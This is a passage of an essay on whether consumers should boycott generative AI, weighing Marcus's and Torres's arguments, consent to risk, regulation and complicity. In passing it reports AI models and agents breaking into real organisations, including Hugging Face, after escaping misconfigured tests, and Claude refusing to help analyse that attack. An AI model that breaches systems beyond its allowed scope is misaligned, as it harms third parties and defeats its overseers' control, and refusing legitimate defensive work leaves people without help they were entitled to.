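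The surge in Claude's downloads followed the refusal and began only three days after the policy changed. A dispute over autonomous weapons attracts wide news coverage, while a revised safety policy is hard to explain in an Instagram post. If customers reward only the stands they hear about, a company has a reason to be principled in public disputes but less reason to keep difficult promises that few people have read.

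Anthropic's record on controlling its models is no better evidence for switching. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of the intrusions happened as early as April, soon after many people had left ChatGPT for Claude. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, also in July. Anthropic deserves credit for making the intrusions public, but neither company had kept its models contained.

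Anyone who moved to Claude in March to reward Anthropic for its care therefore had reason to reconsider in August. She might decide that Anthropic was still better than OpenAI, since only Anthropic had turned down a powerful customer. But her payments encourage good conduct only if she would stop paying when that conduct got worse. Otherwise she is just funding another competitor in the race.

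## Calls to boycott the whole industry, September to December 2026

QuitGPT asked people to leave one company, and most of those who left could keep using AI. In September 2026, a few critics asked people to give up AI products altogether because they thought the products were dangerous. Their demand is much closer to the argument about the race, but it asks far more of users, so it needs a better case that the race is wrong.

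### Marcus's argument

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI smarter than people shares human aims.

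The next day, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of chatbots, used Hubinger's words to call for a boycott of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or code. The argument of Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The frontier companies admit that they are doing something irreversible and extremely dangerous, and the public has not consented to it.
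2. Their products already cause harm and could cause much more.
3. The companies have no serious plan for reducing the risks.
4. The government is too close to the industry and has no plan either.
5. Therefore the public should boycott generative AI.

The conclusion needs one more premise. Either a boycott would help, or people shouldn't support such companies even if it wouldn't.

The employees' statements are good evidence that the companies have no plan, because insiders would know if there were one and have little reason to deny it. They are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and people who fear AI may be more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety.

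Marcus disagrees with his main source about extinction. He doesn't expect it, because he thinks humans are too scattered and too resilient for machines to kill them all. He fears engineered diseases, wars started by false information and attacks on power or water supplies, and he blames the systems' unreliability, not their intelligence.

He can still use Hubinger's testimony, because whether people are reckless depends partly on what they believe. A man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd acts wrongly even if the gun is empty. Similarly, a company whose leaders believe they may kill everyone acts wrongly by its own standards, even if they are mistaken. But the testimony gives less support to a case against customers. If the gun is empty, the shop that sold it has not helped to hurt anyone. How much harm a subscriber contributes to likewise depends on the real danger, whatever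 the company's staff believe.

Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. On his view, a subscriber endangers people mainly by helping to pay for later models. Marcus's second premise covers today's products as well. Earlier in the year, he had called generative AI a net negative for society in *The growing AI backlash*, blaming it for fraud, fake pornography, surveillance and damage to education. But he made an exception for a few uses, above all writing code, where he saw clear value. Programmers are among the AI companies' most valuable customers, so his boycott would require the most from the people whose use he considers most worthwhile.

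Marcus wants the companies to stop building, or at least releasing, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions and respect human values. He does not want a permanent ban, and he would end the boycott once the companies "get their house in order". Unlike QuitGPT's demands, his would slow the race, but no company could meet it soon, and people would disagree about whether one had. A company that expects the boycott to continue whatever it does gains little by complying.

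### What followed the call

Nobody seems to have organised a boycott in response to Marcus's essay by December. He had called a boycott a last resort that he was leaning towards, and he soon wrote mostly about other things. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), published on 24 October, adds a wave of computer break-ins to his list of harms. His newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, carried a dozen posts between mid-October and mid-November. Several were about a fall in the stock market, and none had "boycott" in its title.

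Protest groups did grow. Sign-ups to PauseAI, an alliance of campaign groups in 17 countries, quadrupled after the summer's news of AI agents breaking into computer systems, according to *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, srednja.hr's Croatian summary of a *Guardian* article. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 people volunteered. Pull the Plug, a smaller British group with about 300 members and money from an anonymous donor in the technology industry, interrupted a London dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. People who join such groups do not necessarily stop using AI.

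Meanwhile, customers were leaving chatbots in large numbers for ordinary reasons. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel and two other economists studied the card payments of 82 million American consumers, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The economists estimate that 20 to 45 percent of customers, depending on the company, are still paying a year later. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and some customers who seemed to leave may have come back or paid in another way.

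If the same range applied to ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers worldwide, 55 to 80 million would leave within a year, or 150,000 to 220,000 a day. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claim to have caused would then equal about one day's ordinary losses. A company could easily miss a boycott of that size in its sales figures unless the people who left said why.

The study also found that customers switched more when a company released a major new model. This suggests that users also contribute to the race by always moving to the newest model, which rewards companies for getting ahead. Someone who stays with a model that is good enough for her doesn't add to that reward, even if she pays the same $20 a month. She can therefore contribute a little less to the race without giving up chatbots, though her money still goes to a company competing in it.

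### Whether the companies need people's consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Torres (2026) told readers to boycott AI five days before Marcus did. Torres argues that the companies are tyrannical because they impose on everyone, without asking permission, a technology that they themselves say might be fatal. If the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that his new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would stop him at once, and Torres thinks they should treat the heads of AI companies the same way.

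Imposing a risk can't always require consent, or nobody could drive, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Most people accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments make the traffic laws. If Hubinger is right, the AI race does badly on risk and on democratic control. A 10 percent chance of death over ten years is about 1 percent a year, more than 80 times an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads. If the true chance is one in a billion, the race is far safer than driving, and the objection that people didn't consent to it is much weaker.

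The companies have more to say on the second count. They expect AI to cure diseases and make people richer, which would also benefit those at risk. Another possible benefit is security. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column from the American right, argues that people who defend computer systems need models at least as capable as the attackers'. It reports that Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse the July attack, but Claude refused and the company turned to a Chinese model. This is a stronger reason to give defenders good tools than to build more dangerous ones, since attackers will get those too.

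No one could ask eight billion people, so the realistic demand is that a legitimate public body decide. American federal law did not regulate AI models in September 2026. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, both opposed strict rules. One could say that voters gave the companies permission by electing these two men, but Americans can't consent on behalf of Kenyans. Marcus's fourth premise also casts doubt on this permission, because a government too close to an industry may not represent the public.

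The fact that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week does not mean that they all support the race. Someone who wants help with a letter has not agreed to a contest to build something smarter than all of humanity. Even if she had, she could consent only for herself, and the danger would also fall on people who have never used a chatbot.

### The claim that someone worse would win

The companies' main defence is that abstaining would leave AI development to less careful developers. Anthropic used this argument in February to justify withdrawing its promise to pause. Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious than OpenAI, likewise said that its staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

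Anthropic's defence of staying in the race can be sound even if the race is a disaster. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent with Anthropic in the race, 10 percent if it drops out, and 2 percent if all the companies slow down together. In that case Anthropic does good by staying in, yet the companies together impose six percentage points of avoidable risk. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, the chance might be only 7 percent without it, in which case the defence fails. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the people at Anthropic who estimate them have careers and shares that depend on the answer.

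At most one company can be the most careful, so the defence can't excuse them all. It also doesn't excuse a company that opposes a joint slowdown, because under the defence, taking part in the race is the best choice only while there is no such slowdown. At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's signature is consistent with the defence, but it would be better evidence that Anthropic supports a slowdown if the company had given something up for it.

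The same reasoning applies between countries. Marcus expects critics to ask about China and replies that it is time to make a deal with it. According to Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Chinese models that anyone can download are about four months behind the best American ones. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, the United States would lose its lead by pausing for more than four months. A boycott by American customers has the same weakness because it cannot bind Chinese companies, whereas a treaty could.

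So the claim that the race is wrong is most plausible when it is about what the companies and governments do together. This complicates the charge against an individual customer, because if Anthropic is right to stay in the race, someone who pays it may be contributing to a defensible choice even if the race as a whole is wrong.

### Whether fear of AI serves the companies

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-born writer and technology activist, thinks critics such as Torres are repeating the industry's advertising. He calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts boosters' claims about how powerful a technology is and adds that this is bad. In his account, AI companies can't earn back what they spend on a model because customers can easily leave for a better one, so they have to keep spending just to stay where they are. They would like to agree to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids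 that, and Chinese companies would carry on. He thinks a frightening story about superintelligence might persuade the government to allow such a deal and protect them from Chinese competitors.

Townhall reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. It argues that large companies could easily afford licences and compulsory audits, but that the expense would ruin start-ups. It says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which together take nearly 90 percent of AI revenue, want rules to crush smaller competitors. The agents that breached Hugging Face broke into the systems of a real company outside their safety test, yet Townhall dismisses the breach as a test that did its job by revealing a fault, like a crash test.

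Fear may well be useful to the companies, but that is little evidence of whether it is justified. A company might ask for a joint slowdown because it cynically wants relief from competition, or because it is frightened and wants to slow down without losing to a reckless rival. The sacrifices a company makes on its own are better evidence, and the record is mixed. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Coxon gave up his job and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

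If Doctorow is right, users still bear some responsibility, but mainly for the harm he thinks the industry does to workers, which he discusses in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), and for the damage that a collapse of the AI boom would do. He also claims that the companies lose money on every new customer. If so, a boycott would at first save them money and could hurt them only by discouraging investors. OpenAI's large losses don't settle whether his claim is true, because they include the cost of research as well as of serving customers.

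### Whether refusal can stop AI

Some people who share the boycotters' anger think their method is hopeless. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), Alice Cecile, a programmer and former ecologist, agrees that AI does terrible harm through surveillance, lost jobs, propaganda and pollution, though she is sceptical about the risk of extinction. She argues that people cannot uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it. She says boycotts might help but won't *work*, so critics have to accept this and aim at something larger.

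The companies' financial accounts support her view. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly to businesses, so they would keep about two thirds of their combined revenue if every individual subscriber quit. Google could pay for its models with advertising revenue. A boycott also can't remove models that people have already downloaded.

But Marcus wants to delay the next generation of models, not eliminate AI. Building those models would take a great deal of money that the companies haven't yet earned. Losing a third of their revenue, and the investors who were counting on its growth, would probably delay them. Cecile's argument therefore works better against people who hope to return to a world without chatbots than against people who want time to make AI safer. Both groups still have to explain how they would persuade tens of millions of subscribers to cancel.

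Believing that refusal is hopeless can also make it hopeless, because many people will leave only if they expect others to. Britt Paris, who studies the internet's infrastructure, argues in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (2026) that the industry cultivates this belief. She compares talk of inevitable AI with the promises that railway and dot-com promoters made to attract money. She also points out that users find it hard to turn AI off in email and search engines. A boycotter who cancels ChatGPT may therefore still use Google's AI without having chosen to. Cecile admits that her view sounds like the boosters' slogan, but denies that being unable to abolish AI means people must adopt it.

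### Boycotting and asking for laws

A law would avoid most of a boycott's problems because it would bind every company and every customer. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator. Representative Lori Trahan was promoting a milder bill, the Frontier Act. According to Callahan's *Boston professor says former Anthropic researcher's warning about AI*, it would require companies to report incidents and accept independent checks, and would give the government a "pause button" for models that pose an imminent risk of catastrophe.

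The prospects for regulation by Congress were poor. Johnson said that Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building AI, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by Johnson's reasoning Congress could never have regulated medicine or aeroplanes. In November, Meta's head of AI, Alexander Wang, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and members of Congress were still calling for a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Marcus had testified hopefully to the Senate in 2023, but he turned to a boycott because he had lost faith in Congress regulating AI.

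One person can boycott and also write to Congress, as Torres recommends, but doing one may make people feel excused from the other. The behavioural economists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found some evidence of this in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). In six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy, participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. Hagmann and colleagues suggest that the easy measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little it would achieve, support for the tax no longer fell.

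These experiments tested a mild government policy, whereas cancelling a subscription is a personal sacrifice. Someone who has given up ChatGPT may become more committed to the cause and want a law that makes others do the same. The danger seems greatest when organisers advertise a boycott as easy and powerful. If the carbon experiments are a guide, campaigners can reduce that danger by admitting that cancelling achieves little without a law.

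### What moved the companies in 2026

Customers can claim part of the credit for OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon, but the amendments did nothing to slow the race.

The breach of Hugging Face affected training more directly than QuitGPT, which had not stopped it at all. The following month, OpenAI halted work on its latest models for two weeks, then resumed it under tighter controls. A company that has lost control of its own agents has reasons to stop training regardless of its customers' opinions, since it may face lawsuits, new laws and further break-ins.

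Staff changed what the companies' leaders said. Coxon resigned on a Tuesday, and by the end of that week Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had all called for more restraint. Amodei had already signed the July letter, though, so Coxon can't have persuaded him. Employees give up little by signing a letter. If the thousand signatories had refused to work on the next model, they would have been much harder to ignore, because companies can't easily replace experienced researchers.

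Governments had the most power but used little of it to slow the companies down. In February, the American government instead demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models.

Local residents may have done more than any of these groups to limit what the companies could build. Campaigns that stopped or delayed data centres cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025, according to a report cited by Waging Nonviolence (2026). The figure probably includes the full price of projects that companies only postponed or moved, so their real loss must be much smaller. Even 1 percent of that figure, though, would be more than 30 times the $48 million a year that QuitGPT's cancellations were worth. At least 142 groups in 24 American states were campaigning against data centres. A few hundred people can stop a data centre by objecting at a planning meeting, but would have no effect by cancelling their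 subscriptions.

### Public concern and personal responsibility

Many Americans dislike the way AI is developing. Salon reports a Pew Research Center poll in which 16 percent expected AI to be good for society and 40 percent expected it to be bad. In another, taken in August 2026, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life and 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned, according to Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* These figures support Torres's claim that the public has not agreed to the race. They don't show that most people want to stop it, because someone may be concerned about cheating in schools and have no view on superintelligence.

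It is harder to say how many people abstain from AI on principle. Cecile mentions "AI vegans", who refuse to use it because they don't want to be complicit. In the card payment data, 97 percent of the American consumers sampled did not pay for a chatbot, but most of them were probably content with a free one or had no use for any.

Few people blame users. In one 2026 survey on who is responsible, 48.9 percent of respondents named governments, 46.7 percent companies and only 11.6 percent users. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some respondents must have named more than one. They may have been saying who should fix the problem rather than who is at fault, and many were presumably users themselves. Still, their answers roughly match most theories of complicity, which hold users much less responsible than the people who make the decisions.

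### Using AI while wanting to restrict it

Some defenders of the industry call its critics hypocrites. Cyrus Beschloss runs a company that lets people sell their personal data to businesses, including AI developers. He said of people who oppose AI and its data centres that "they're using it", and suggested that they would feel differently if closing the data centres meant losing ChatGPT. On Reddit, many people replied that they would gladly give it up. One wrote that they used three chatbots regularly and "would welcome their destruction". Saying this in a comment is easy, so the replies don't show what people would really do.

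But a person can consistently keep her subscription and vote for a law that would end it. As in the earlier example of a million subscribers, she may lose by quitting alone but gain if everyone quits. Similarly, someone can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. Even if the subscriber were a hypocrite, she could still be right about the danger.

This defence doesn't cover every kind of wrong. An American slave owner who said he favoured abolition, but would free his own slaves only when everyone else had to free theirs, was wronging particular people every day and could have stopped. Similarly, if paying for ChatGPT is wrong in itself because it means taking part in the race, supporting a law doesn't excuse it. The defence works for people who object to the total effect of everyone's subscriptions, as most critics of the race do.

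Waiting for a rule that binds everyone also brings obligations, and someone who meets none of them is using her support for a law as an excuse. She should help bring the rule about by voting, writing to her representative or giving money to people who campaign for it. She should be ready to accept the rule even if her favourite chatbot stops improving or becomes more expensive. She could sign an assurance contract, which would protect her from quitting alone. She should also take the easy steps, such as turning off training on her conversations or dropping a plan she hardly uses. And she can't condemn other people merely for subscribing.

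The companies defend themselves with the same kind of argument. Townhall points out that they could slow down whenever they liked, and they reply that they want a rule for everyone and won't stop alone. A subscriber who accepts this reasoning for herself has to take it seriously when the companies use it. She can still hold them to a much stricter standard, because they have lobbyists, the attention of presidents and control over what they train next. This means they can do far more than she can to bring the rule about, and can also do far more harm while they wait for it.
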